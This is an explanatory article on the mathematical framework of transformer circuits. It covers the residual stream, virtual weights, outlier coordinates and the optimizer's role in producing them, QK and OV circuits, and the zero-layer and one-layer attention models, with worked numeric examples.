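# The mathematical framework of transformer circuits and the residual stream

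## What is the residual stream?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. The usual equations for it follow an order that a computer can run efficiently. The mathematical framework of transformer circuits rewrites the same computation so that people can study the network's parts separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, introduced it. The framework belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a trained network computes from the numbers inside it, much as a programmer might work back from a compiled program to its source code. A "circuit" is a group of parts that together carry out some recognizable step. The framework is built on a running sum called the residual stream, and the parts of a transformer are easiest to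 understand by what they add to it.

### The parts of a transformer

Most language models are "decoder-only" transformers, which take a text and give probabilities for what comes next. The text enters as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 50,000 entries. The embedding matrix W_E turns the token at each position into a vector of d numbers, where d ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

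The layers alternate between attention layers and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer moves information between positions. It consists of small units called attention heads, which run in parallel. Each head mixes information from the current and earlier positions and adds the result at the current one. An MLP layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by another matrix to get back to d numbers. The values just after the nonlinear function are the layer's neurons, and there are typically 4d of them.

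Before a layer reads a vector, layer normalization rescales it to a standard size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale. The original version, LayerNorm, also subtracts the average of the d coordinates from each one, a step the newer RMSNorm leaves out.

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix W_U turns the vector at each position into one score per vocabulary token, called the token's logit. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so token i with logit z_i gets probability exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j). *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the equations for every part, with vectors written as rows. Elhage and colleagues write vectors as columns, which reverses the order of every matrix product.

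### A running sum

A transformer layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes an output and adds that output to the vector. Let t be the token, written as a column with a single 1 at its place in the vocabulary, and let o_k be the output of layer k at this position. After n layers the vector is

x_n = W_E t + o_1 + o_2 + … + o_n

This sum is the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues think of it as a communication channel between the layers, and it does no computation itself. The standard transformer has one stream per position, but *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes a few designs that split it in two, with attention adding to one stream and the MLP layers to the other.

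To "read" from the stream means to multiply it by an input matrix W_I. Matrix multiplication distributes over a sum, so the next layer receives

W_I x_n = W_I W_E t + W_I o_1 + … + W_I o_n

If we ignore normalization, whose rescaling depends on the whole vector, the residual stream carries every earlier layer's output as a separate term in a sum. Layer 30 can therefore read what layer 2 wrote as directly as layer 3 can. Without the residual stream, layer 2's output would reach layer 30 only after each of the 27 layers in between had transformed it.

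The idea of a residual stream is older than the transformer. Elhage and colleagues trace it to LSTMs and highway networks, from Jürgen Schmidhuber's group, and then to ResNets, the residual networks that became standard in image recognition. A transformer's stream is linear from end to end, whereas ResNets apply a nonlinear function to the stream itself or each time a layer reads from it.

### Virtual weights

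Suppose layer 1 computes some numbers a and writes them to the stream through an output matrix W_O^1 (superscripts number the layers). Its output is then o_1 = W_O^1 a. When layer 2 reads with W_I^2, the part of its input that comes from layer 1 is

W_I^2 o_1 = (W_I^2 W_O^1) a

The product W_I^2 W_O^1 is a matrix of virtual weights. The model never stores it, but it acts like a set of weights connecting layer 1 directly to layer 2. One can compute such a matrix for any pair of layers, even distant ones.

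For example, a residual stream might have three coordinates. Layer 1 computes a number a and writes it along (1, 2, 0), which adds (a, 2a, 0) to the stream. Layer 2 reads a weighted sum of the coordinates, with weights (3, 1, 0). The virtual weight between the layers is 3·1 + 1·2 + 0·0 = 5, so layer 2 receives 5a from layer 1, plus any contribution from the embedding.

If layer 3 reads with (0, 0, 4), its virtual weight from layer 1 is 0·1 + 0·2 + 4·0 = 0, so changing a doesn't change what layer 3 gets directly from layer 1. The two layers use separate subspaces of the stream (a subspace is a set of directions, such as a line or a plane through the origin). A layer gets nothing directly from layer 1 exactly when its reading direction is perpendicular to layer 1's writing direction. This can happen even if the layer reads from both of the coordinates that layer 1 writes to. For example, a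 layer that reads with (2, −1, 7) has a virtual weight of 2·1 − 1·2 + 7·0 = 0.

In a real layer, *a* is a long list of numbers, and the entry in row i and column j of the virtual weights is how strongly the earlier layer's output j feeds the later layer's input i. An attention head has three input matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, so it has three sets of virtual weights from each earlier layer.

### Subspaces and bandwidth

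Elhage and colleagues give 64 or 128 dimensions as common sizes for an attention head, perhaps a tenth to a hundredth of the residual stream's width, so two heads can easily write to subspaces that do not interact. What a layer writes stays available to all later layers unless one of them writes its negative. Elhage and colleagues also found that in wide models the embeddings and unembeddings mostly occupy a fairly small fraction of the dimensions, which leaves room for what the layers write.

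The residual stream's capacity is still limited. One MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. In a 50-layer model, the first 25 layers therefore have 25 × 4 = 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and the last 25 have about as many. At each token position, all the information that the first 25 layers pass to the last 25 has to fit in the stream's d dimensions.

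The usual explanation of how the residual stream can hold so much information involves features, which are properties of the input that a model represents, such as "this word is a plural" or "this text is computer code". Researchers usually take each feature to be a direction in the space of the model's activations (the numbers the model computes on a given input). A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another. A model that represents more than d features must therefore use overlapping directions, so a layer that reads one feature also picks up a little of others. This arrangement is called superposition.

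Many neurons may be inactive on a given text or duplicate each other, so the neuron count alone does not prove that the stream is overcrowded. Elhage and colleagues still expected the stream as a whole to be unusually hard to interpret, which was a large part of why they studied virtual weights between particular layers instead.

### Why single coordinates should mean nothing

Let R be a rotation matrix, so that R^T R = I. Multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by R on the left, including W_E, and every matrix that reads from it by R^T on the right, including W_U. The stream now holds Rx where it used to hold x. A layer that reads from it gets

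(W_I R^T)(R x) = W_I x

which is what it got before, and all the virtual weights stay the same too. RMSNorm does not spoil this, because a rotation leaves the length of a vector unchanged and one can first move the learned scales into the next matrix.

The model's behavior cannot depend on which axes the residual stream uses. The stream therefore has no privileged basis, meaning that nothing in the architecture makes a single coordinate a more natural place for a feature than any other direction. One would expect a feature to spread over all d coordinates, with about 1/√d of its size in each. In an MLP, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons would change the output. A single neuron is therefore more likely to be meaningful than a single stream coordinate.

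### Trained models have unusual coordinates anyway

Trained models, however, have outlier coordinates, whose values are much larger than the rest. Researchers found them in 2021 in models the size of BERT, an early language model, as *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) recounts. In 2022, Tim Dettmers and colleagues reported them in large language models, with values up to 20 times larger than in any other coordinate. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah investigated the cause in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023).

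They worked with a model of 200 million parameters and a stream of 1,280 dimensions, and counted any value above 6 in absolute size as an outlier. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates produced such values somewhere in the test text. To avoid relying on an arbitrary threshold, they also measured kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the square of the variance. A vector that points in a random direction has entries that look like draws from a normal distribution, for which kurtosis is 3. A much higher value means that a few coordinates are unusually large, but a value of 3 does not prove that the axes are arbitrary. The model's kurtosis was far above 3 in layer after layer, and dropped to almost exactly 3 when they applied a random rotation to the same vectors.

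*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) uses this to store a model's numbers in few bits. Outliers make that hard because one huge value stretches the scale and the rest get rounded away. *QuaRot* multiplied a rotation into the weights of Llama 2 models, which removed the outliers from the stream without changing the output. The 70-billion-parameter model then ran in 4 bits, and its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rose by at most 0.47.

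Rotation symmetry, then, holds in real models, and something in training still picks out the axes. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah tested the candidates:

- **LayerNorm** treats coordinates individually through its learned scales. They replaced it with an RMSNorm that has a single scale for all coordinates. The model performed equally well and its outliers were, if anything, more extreme.
- **Rounding error** in the computer's arithmetic might favor keeping large and small values in separate coordinates. They rotated a finished model at random, and its test loss of about 3.02 moved by less than it does from one random seed to another. They also trained models with random rotations built in between the stream and the layers, and these learned just as well.

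When all layers shared one built-in rotation, the stream's kurtosis was 3, but the outliers reappeared in the coordinates the layers used for their own computation. When each read and write had a different rotation, the outliers almost vanished. The layers seem to produce large outliers only when they all share the same axes.

### The case against Adam

This left the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Adam, long the default for language models, divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients. If the first gradient is (3, 4), Adam divides each entry by its own size and steps along (1, 1), at an angle to the gradient. If the axes are rotated so that the same gradient is (5, 0), Adam steps along (1, 0), straight down the gradient. The path of training therefore depends on the choice of axes. Singh (2026) explains in *The Loss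 Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* that this happens in general because squaring a vector entry by entry and then rotating it gives a different result from rotating it first. Plain gradient descent and the newer optimizer Muon have no entry-by-entry squaring step.

After ruling out other explanations, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah suspected that the Adam optimizer causes the privileged basis in the residual stream, but they said that they had not proved it. Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream*, tested this by training a 12-million-parameter model on children's stories, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, which needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. Excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3, rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD. He, Noci and colleagues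 (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training*, found that raising a constant in Adam's formula, which weakens the adjustment of each weight, reduced the outliers.

Caples and Neuhaus's result comes from one very small model, though they called it conclusive. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) varied more design choices in models of about 130 million parameters. Their optimizer, OrthoAdam, applies a random rotation to each gradient, runs Adam on the rotated gradient and rotates the result back. Their modified softmax adds 1 to the denominator, so that an attention head can attend to nothing.

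| Optimizer | Normalization | Attention softmax | Kurtosis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adam | RMSNorm, single scale | modified | 140.0 |
| SGD with momentum | RMSNorm, single scale | modified | 5.0 |
| SGD without momentum | RMSNorm, single scale | modified | 3.2 |
| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm, single scale | modified | 3.0 |
| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm, scale per coordinate | modified | 380.9 |
| OrthoAdam | LayerNorm | modified | 188.4 |
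| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm, single scale | ordinary | 323.0 |

The first four rows support the case against Adam. The next two show that learned scales for each coordinate can bring the outliers back without Adam's dependence on the axes, so that dependence is not necessary. The last row is harder to explain, because softmax acts on attention scores, not on the stream's coordinates. In longer runs with that combination, the remaining outliers were mostly at the first token of the text.

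The largest test gave a similar result. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, trained models of 1.4 billion parameters and measured an excess kurtosis of 1,818.56 with Adam. Switching to Muon for everything except the embeddings only reduced it to 1,575.12. It fell to 0.04 when they also made two other changes, using a single normalization scale and adding learned matrices after the embedding and before the unembedding. With only one of those two changes, it was 66.69 or 703.23, depending on which they used. The model trained with the full recipe stayed free of outliers through a trillion tokens. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the developers of GLM-5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 have moved to Muon, but Park and colleagues' results give little reason to expect that this switch alone eliminated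 outliers in those models.

### Accidental, but not idle

Chance appears to determine which coordinates stand out. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, compared three training runs of Pythia-410m, an open research model, with different random seeds. The three largest coordinates were numbers 357, 130 and 966 in the first run, 110, 345 and 27 in the second, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third, so an outlier coordinate's number has no meaning in another model. In the first run, the largest coordinates had settled by about step 4,000 of 143,000.

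The coordinates can still affect a model's computation, and the standard test is ablation, which means removing a component's output, or replacing it with a neutral value, and seeing what changes. The choice of replacement matters, and *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) tries two, holding the outlier coordinates either at zero or at the median value for the layer. McClendon and colleagues ablated the outliers of Pythia-410m at step 16,000 and measured how much attention the heads paid to the "sink" token, usually the first in the text, where attention collects when no other token is relevant. Removing a single outlier lowered that attention by between 0.004 and 0.015. Removing the top three together lowered it by 0.08, about three times the sum of their separate effects. The coordinates compensate for one another, so testing them only one at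 a time would suggest that none of them mattered much.

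## What does a single attention head do?

An attention head's weights determine how much the head attends to each position and what it adds to the residual stream as a result. The usual equations combine the two, but a few lines of algebra separate them.

### Queries, keys and values

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer as a translation model, and their description of attention is still the usual one. Let x_j be the residual stream vector at position j. A head of width d_head has three matrices with d_head rows and d columns, which turn x_j into three shorter vectors:

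- the query, q_j = W_Q x_j
- the key, k_j = W_K x_j
- the value, v_j = W_V x_j

To compute its output at a destination position i, the head scores each source position j by the dot product of query and key, s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d_head. Softmax turns the scores into weights:

A_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im)

An attention head averages the values v_j using a table of weights A, called the attention pattern, in which each row adds up to 1. The result vector for position i is r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j. In a language model, the sum runs only over positions up to i.

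Dividing by √d_head keeps the scores from getting too large. If the entries of q and k were independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product would have variance d_head. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push softmax into a region where its gradients are tiny. The factor is constant, so the formulas below absorb it into W_Q.

A layer has several heads because each head produces only one average per position, blurring together whatever it attends to. The original transformer had 8 heads of width 64 and a stream of 512 dimensions. It stacked the eight result vectors into a column of 512 numbers and multiplied it by one large output matrix.

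### Heads add independently

The stacking makes the heads look entangled, but they are not. Elhage and colleagues cut the large output matrix into side-by-side blocks, one per head, each with 512 rows and 64 columns. Multiplying the blocks by the stacked results gives

W_O^1 r^1 + W_O^2 r^2 + … + W_O^8 r^8

Each head has its own output matrix W_O and adds its own vector to the residual stream. No head uses the output of another head in the same layer. Programmers prefer to concatenate the heads' outputs and multiply them by a single stacked matrix, because one large multiplication runs faster than several small ones. *Talking-Heads Attention* (2020) had already described multi-head attention as a sum of parallel attention layers.

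A layer sums the outputs of its heads, so their order doesn't matter. Even the number of heads is partly arbitrary. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) points out that heads can also be decomposed linearly. For example, a head could be replaced by two copies with the same attention pattern, one with output matrix 0.3 W_O and the other with 0.7 W_O, and the layer would compute the same thing.

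Heads compute independently, but training adjusts them all together, so what one head learns depends on the others. Elhage and colleagues mention that a head may give a token zero weight only because another head already attends to it and does the same job.

### Two matrices instead of four

A head has four matrices, but they always act in pairs. Applying W_O to the result vector gives the head's output at position i:

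h(x)_i = W_O Σ_j A_ij W_V x_j = Σ_j A_ij (W_O W_V) x_j

The product W_OV = W_O W_V is the OV circuit. It determines what the head adds at the destination for each source it attends to. The same step works for the scores:

s_ij = (W_Q x_i)^T (W_K x_j) = x_i^T (W_Q^T W_K) x_j

The product W_QK = W_Q^T W_K is the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. The head's behavior depends only on this product, the OV circuit W_OV = W_O W_V, and the residual stream. Queries, keys and values are intermediate results in computing it.

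The products W_QK and W_OV are both d × d matrices, where d is the width of the residual stream. No one would run a model using these full matrices, because they have more entries than the smaller matrices they are made from. With a stream of width 512 and a head of width 64, W_OV has 262,144 entries, while W_O and W_V together have 65,536.

The separate roles of the QK and OV circuits are also visible in large models. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined a head in Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 3.5 that responds to rhyme. In one text, it attends from the end of "gleam" back to the line break after "dream". The largest contribution to the attention score comes from pairing a destination-side feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a source-side feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The QK circuit does all the matching of sounds, and the OV circuit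 only copies the line break, as it would in a head that repeats text word for word.

The QK circuit can favor sources that differ from the destination. For example, another head in the same model attends from a country to places that do not belong to it. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that list five cities as being in one country, although one is foreign. In 98% of them, the country's token attended more to the foreign city than to any other city. They then measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. The average similarity between a country and its own cities was +0.17 in the residual stream but −0.47 between the country's query and the cities' keys, so W_Q and W_K had reversed the relationship. This explains the head's behavior on the test sentences, but it followed the pattern less consistently on ordinary text, and Luger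 and colleagues regard it as only partly understood.

### The tensor notation

The formula for h(x)_i covers one position at a time. To cover all of them, let x be the whole table of stream vectors, one for each position. Elhage and colleagues then write the head as

h(x) = (A ⊗ W_OV) x

The symbol ⊗ denotes the tensor product, also known as the Kronecker product. A ⊗ W_OV transforms the table of vectors in two steps. A mixes the positions, so the new vector at position i is a weighted average of the old ones, with the weights in row i of A. W_OV multiplies each vector separately, using the same matrix at every position. The steps can happen in either order, since multiplying an average by a matrix gives the same result as averaging the multiplied vectors.

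Tensor products multiply side by side, (A ⊗ W)(B ⊗ V) = AB ⊗ WV. Writing Id for "leave this side alone", the three steps of the usual account collapse into one:

(Id ⊗ W_O)(A ⊗ Id)(Id ⊗ W_V) = A ⊗ W_O W_V

On the right, A says which positions information moves between and W_OV says what happens to it on the way.

### A head of width 1

Suppose the stream has three coordinates and the head has width 1, so queries, keys and values are single numbers. W_Q reads coordinate 2, W_K and W_V both read coordinate 1, and W_O writes to coordinate 3. The text has two positions, a source with stream vector (2, 0, 0) and a destination with stream vector (0, 1, 0), so the destination's query is 1.

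| | Source | Destination |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stream vector | (2, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Key | 2 | 0 |
| Score (query × key) | 2 | 0 |
| Attention weight | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Value | 2 | 0 |
| Weight × value | 1.76 | 0 |

The source's weight is e² / (e² + e⁰) = 7.39 / 8.39, or about 0.88. The head's output at the destination is (0, 0, 1.76), and adding it to the stream there gives (0, 1, 1.76). The head has moved most of the source's coordinate 1 into the destination's coordinate 3.

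Here, W_QK has a 1 in row 2, column 1, and zeros everywhere else, so the score is high when the destination has a large coordinate 2 and the source has a large coordinate 1. W_OV has a single 1 in row 3, column 1, which moves coordinate 1 to coordinate 3.

### Low rank

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its output can take. Both matrices in the example have rank 1, because everything the head moves passes through one number. In general, W_OV and W_QK have rank at most d_head, however wide the stream is. A head of width 64 on a stream of 512 can move information from at most 64 dimensions of the source and write it into at most 64 dimensions of the destination. Its queries and keys can likewise each depend on at most 64 dimensions. A single neuron reads only one direction and writes only one. Luger and colleagues give the higher rank of heads as one reason heads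 are harder to visualize than neurons.

A model can get around the limit on what it moves by giving two heads the same attention pattern. Their outputs then add up to

(A ⊗ W_OV^1) x + (A ⊗ W_OV^2) x = (A ⊗ (W_OV^1 + W_OV^2)) x

which is a single head of up to twice the rank. Elhage and colleagues report that models sometimes do this.

The same trick does not work for the QK circuit, because each head applies softmax to its own scores before the heads' outputs are added. *Quality over Quantity in Attention Layers* compares full-rank and low-rank heads on a function based on finding the nearest neighbor of a vector. It proves that one full-rank head can represent this function for texts of any length, while low-rank heads cannot even approximate it on short texts unless their number grows exponentially with the width of the stream. The function was chosen to demonstrate this difference, so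 the proof does not show how often language requires anything like it.

The limit seems to cause problems in practice. Designers often divide the stream's width by the number of heads to get d_head, as in the original transformer, so adding heads makes each one narrower. *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models* identifies this as one reason models have needed such wide streams.

### Why the coordinates of a key mean nothing

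In the example, multiply W_Q by 10 and divide W_K by 10. The query becomes 10 and the source's key becomes 0.2, but the score is still 2. More generally, take any invertible matrix M of size d_head × d_head and replace W_Q by M W_Q and W_K by (M^T)⁻¹ W_K. Then

(M W_Q)^T (M^T)⁻¹ W_K = W_Q^T M^T (M^T)⁻¹ W_K = W_Q^T W_K

and W_QK has not changed. On the other side, replacing W_V by M W_V and W_O by W_O M⁻¹ leaves W_OV unchanged.

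M allows more freedom than the rotations of the residual stream, because it can also stretch some directions and shrink others. So neither the direction nor the size of a single coordinate of a key, query or value has a fixed meaning. Rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an amount that depends on their position, allows fewer choices of M for W_Q and W_K. Heads that share keys and values also have to share the choice of M. Training may still favor certain coordinates, as it does in the stream, but the head's function doesn't require it.

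Methods that work on the separate matrices can go wrong because of this. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that scaling W_Q up and W_K down changes their gradients in opposite directions. A ranking of heads by gradient size can therefore change even though the model still computes the same function.

The QK and OV products avoid the problem. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, wanted to average the weights of separately trained models, so they had to match the heads of one model to those of the other. They rotated one model's residual stream to match the other's, then compared the heads' QK and OV products instead of their raw weights. With this and several other alignment steps, they could move in a straight line from the weights of one 160-million-parameter language model to those of another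 with almost no rise in the loss. The result supports the whole procedure but doesn't show how much the two products contributed.

Changing the architecture can also give the coordinates a meaning. In *Legible-by-Construction*, Oskin (2026) passed each value coordinate through a sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so that the coordinate can work as a detector for some property of the token. In several 125-million-parameter designs that used this idea and added training pressure toward selective responses, 44% to 62% of the value coordinates became selective detectors. However, W_O and W_V can no longer be combined into one matrix, because the sigmoid between them is nonlinear.

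### Freezing the attention pattern

An ordinary head is linear in everything except its attention pattern. Elhage and colleagues use this in a procedure with two runs:

1. Run the model on a text and record the attention pattern of every head.
2. Run it again, but use the recorded patterns instead of computing new ones.

On the same text, the second run gives the same output as the first. The difference is that A is now a table of constants. If the model has no MLP layers, and one also records and fixes the normalization scales, an attention layer turns the stream x into

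(Id + Σ_h A^h ⊗ W_OV^h) x

where Id stands for the stream passing through unchanged. The fixed normalization scales only multiply the columns of each A^h by constants. Embedding and unembedding are matrix multiplications too, so the whole model is a product of fixed matrices applied to the input tokens t:

logits = (Id ⊗ W_U) (Id + Σ_h A^h ⊗ W_OV^h) … (Id ⊗ W_E) t

with one factor in the middle for each layer and a final fixed scale at each position. The logits are therefore linear in the tokens. Apart from any constant bias terms, each logit is a sum of separate contributions, one from each token in the text.

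The real head is nonlinear because softmax is nonlinear. If we double the source vector in the example to (4, 0, 0) and keep the attention pattern frozen, the output doubles from 1.76 to 3.52. The real head recomputes its scores, which raises the source's weight to 0.98 and the output to 3.93. If we instead double the destination vector to (0, 2, 0), the frozen output stays at 1.76, because that vector affects the output only through the query. The real output rises to 1.96.

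Softmax also makes each attention weight depend on all the scores in its row. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) note in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that a score depends only on the two positions it connects, and that it is bilinear, meaning linear in either stream vector while the other stays fixed. If a third position in the example also had a score of 2, the source's weight would fall from 0.88 to 0.47 even though neither the source nor the destination had changed. The head would still be nonlinear without softmax, because the score multiplies two stream vectors and the value adds a third factor from the stream. Doubling the whole stream would therefore multiply the output by eight.

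Freezing attention patterns remains a standard tool. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) froze them, along with normalization scales, to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. They also had to replace the MLP layers with a more tractable substitute. Their method follows information through the OV circuits but leaves out the QK circuits. For example, when the model completed a second mention of "Aunt" with "Sally", they could trace the name to its first appearance in the text but could not explain why the heads had attended to it.

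## What can a transformer compute with no layers, or with one layer of attention?

If we hold an attention-only model's attention patterns fixed, its logits are a sum of contributions from the tokens in the text. When the model has at most one layer, every contribution comes from a table with a row and a column for each vocabulary token. These tables describe the model's whole behavior, and a model with no layers has only one table.

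### No layers: a table of token pairs

A zero-layer model embeds the current token and unembeds it straight away:

logits = W_U W_E t

The product W_U W_E is a square table. Since t has a single 1, multiplying the table by t gives the column for the current token. Row b of column a holds the score that token b gets when the current token is a. The other tokens in the text don't affect this score.

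The best such a model can do is learn bigram statistics, the probabilities P(b | a) that token b comes right after token a. Training minimizes the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. After token a, this average is

−Σ_b P(b | a) log p_b

The loss is smallest when p_b = P(b | a) for every b. Softmax produces these probabilities when each logit is log P(b | a) + c, where c is any number that is the same for all b. Suppose "Francisco" follows "San" 60% of the time, "Diego" 30% and "Jose" 10%. The best logits are then −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30. Adding 5 to all three gives the same probabilities.

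A real model can only approximate this table, because W_U W_E has rank at most d. The small models that Elhage and colleagues studied typically had a stream of 768 dimensions and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. At that size, W_U and W_E together contain about 77 million numbers, while the table has 2.5 billion entries. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports about 130 million distinct bigrams in a large dataset of educational web text, which is 5% of the possible pairs. The other 95% never occur, so their log P(b | a) is minus infinity, and the model only has to make their scores low enough.

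*Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (Levy and Goldberg, 2014) showed that older word embeddings work in much the same way. These methods learn one vector for each word w and another for each context c, a nearby word. In noise-contrastive estimation, training pushes the dot product of the two vectors toward log P(w | c) − log k, where k is the number of random words compared with each real one. This is the zero-layer solution with −log k as the added constant. The popular word2vec method also subtracts log P(w), so that common words do not score highly just for being common. When the vectors have too few dimensions to fit every pair, training fits frequent pairs more closely than rare ones. The same is true of a zero-layer transformer, because each pair counts toward the loss as often as it occurs.

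### Why unembedding does not undo embedding

A useful W_U W_E gives "Obama" a high score when the current token is "Barack", so each token needs one vector as the current token and a different one as the next token. If W_U were the inverse of W_E, as the names suggest, every token would predict itself. *Representational Capacity* (2026) compares each token's two vectors in several models that learn them separately and finds them largely at right angles.

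Many models nevertheless use one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, setting W_U = W_E^T. This is called weight tying, and it saves a lot of parameters in small models. In Pythia-70M, which does not tie them, the two matrices contain over 73% of the model's parameters.

Tying constrains the direct path, the route from embedding to unembedding that skips every layer. Its table becomes W_E^T W_E, whose entries are dot products between embeddings. This table is symmetric, so "Obama" scores as highly after "Barack" as "Barack" does after "Obama". Each token's score for following itself is the squared length of its embedding. If all embeddings had the same length, no other token could score higher, and the direct path would always favor repeating the current token. The layers of a tied model have to correct for this.

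Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, tested whether a tied matrix is more like an embedding or an unembedding. They compared tied and untied versions of the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo, after fitting a linear map to align the vectors. The tied matrix had an average cosine similarity of 0.719 with the untied model's unembedding and 0.525 with its embedding. The two versions also differed in their training data, but the tied matrix was again closer to the unembedding in a comparison of GPT-Neo, which is tied, with Pythia, which is not. This bias seems to arise because the unembedding gets larger gradients early in training, since making the embedding's gradients larger reduced it. According to Lopardo and colleagues, GPT-2 and Gemma tie the matrices, while Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 do not. The Qwen3 family ties them in models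 of up to 4 billion parameters and unties them from 8 billion.

### The direct path in larger models

The term W_U W_E also appears in the equations for larger transformers. It depends only on the current token, so it can still contribute only bigram statistics. Other parts of the model contribute some of these too. Elhage and colleagues found that W_U W_E, the direct path, often helps with pairs that general grammatical rules don't cover, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

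In full-size models, much of the bigram prediction happens outside the direct path from embedding to unembedding. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, searched Pythia and GPT-2 models for a small set of weights that would reproduce bigram predictions with all other weights set to zero. They always kept the embedding and unembedding, so the direct path was available. The search still needed about 10 million weights inside the layers to match bigram predictions as closely as it could, whatever the size of the model, and the largest share were in the first MLP layer. In Pythia-1B, 0.17% of the weights outside the embeddings were enough to produce predictions that had a correlation of 0.959 with the true bigram statistics. The full model's correlation was 0.632, because it uses more than the current token. Removing the subnetwork badly damaged the full model, so later layers appear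 to build on its output.

Models also learn these statistics in a regular order. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) reports that predictions first track how common each token is, then bigrams, then longer sequences up to at least five tokens. Training can stall before a model learns bigrams. *Attention with Markov* trains single-layer transformers on artificial sequences in which each token depends only on the one before. These models can learn the bigram table directly, but they often end up predicting only overall token frequencies.

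### Adding one layer of attention

With a single attention layer, the matrix product for an attention-only model has just three factors:

logits = (Id ⊗ W_U) (Id + Σ_h A^h ⊗ W_OV^h) (Id ⊗ W_E) t

This ignores layer normalization. Multiplying out the brackets gives a sum:

logits = (Id ⊗ W_U W_E) t + Σ_h (A^h ⊗ W_U W_OV^h W_E) t

Elhage and colleagues call this step path expansion, because each term is now a complete path from the input tokens to the logits. The first term is the direct path, exactly as in the zero-layer model. Each of the others goes through one head. At position i, the logits are

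W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij (W_U W_OV^h W_E) t_j

The attention weights A^h_ij come from the tokens as well. Leaving position aside, the score before softmax is t_i^T (W_E^T W_QK^h W_E) t_j. Two vocabulary-by-vocabulary tables therefore describe each head:

- The expanded QK table, W_E^T W_QK^h W_E, gives the attention score for every pair of destination and source tokens.
- The expanded OV table, W_U W_OV^h W_E, gives the effect of every source token on the logit of every possible next token, if the head attends to it fully.

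Suppose the QK table has a large entry for destination B and source A, and the OV table has a large entry for source A and next token C. When the text contains A and later reaches B, the head raises the score of C. This three-token pattern, "A ... B C", is a skip-trigram. Searching the tables for large entries turns up many of them:

| Earlier token | Current token | Promoted next token | Where it occurs |
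| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| " Ralph" | "R" | "alph" | a name split into two tokens |
| `lambda` | `$\` | `lambda` | a Greek letter in LaTeX, a typesetting language |
| `nbsp` | `>&` | `nbsp` | the HTML code for a non-breaking space |
| "Israel" | "K" | "nes" | "Knesset", Israel's parliament |

The first example comes from how tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, handle spaces. They usually join a space to the word that follows, so " Ralph" is one token. When the name comes right after an opening quotation mark, it has no space before it, and the tokenizer splits it into "R" and "alph". A head that attends from "R" back to " Ralph" can help predict "alph" as the next token.

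All but the last of these are forms of copying, which takes up an enormous share of most heads' capacity in these models. The OV table raises the probability of the attended token and, to a lesser extent, of similar tokens. The QK table limits copying to plausible places by directing attention from the current token to earlier tokens that could reasonably follow it. This lets the model adapt a little to the text it is given, although the copying doesn't depend on how the token was used earlier.

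### Keep in bay, keep at mind

Splitting a skip-trigram between two tables forces some mistakes. Suppose a head has learned that "keep ... in" should lead to "mind" and "keep ... at" should lead to "bay". The QK table determines how much "in" and "at" attend to "keep". The OV table determines what "keep" promotes, regardless of which token is attending.

Say that "in" gives "keep" an attention weight of 0.6, "at" gives it 0.4, and the OV entries from "keep" to "mind" and to "bay" are both 5. The head then adds these amounts to the logits:

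| Current token | "mind" | "bay" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "in" | 0.6 × 5 = 3 | 0.6 × 5 = 3 |
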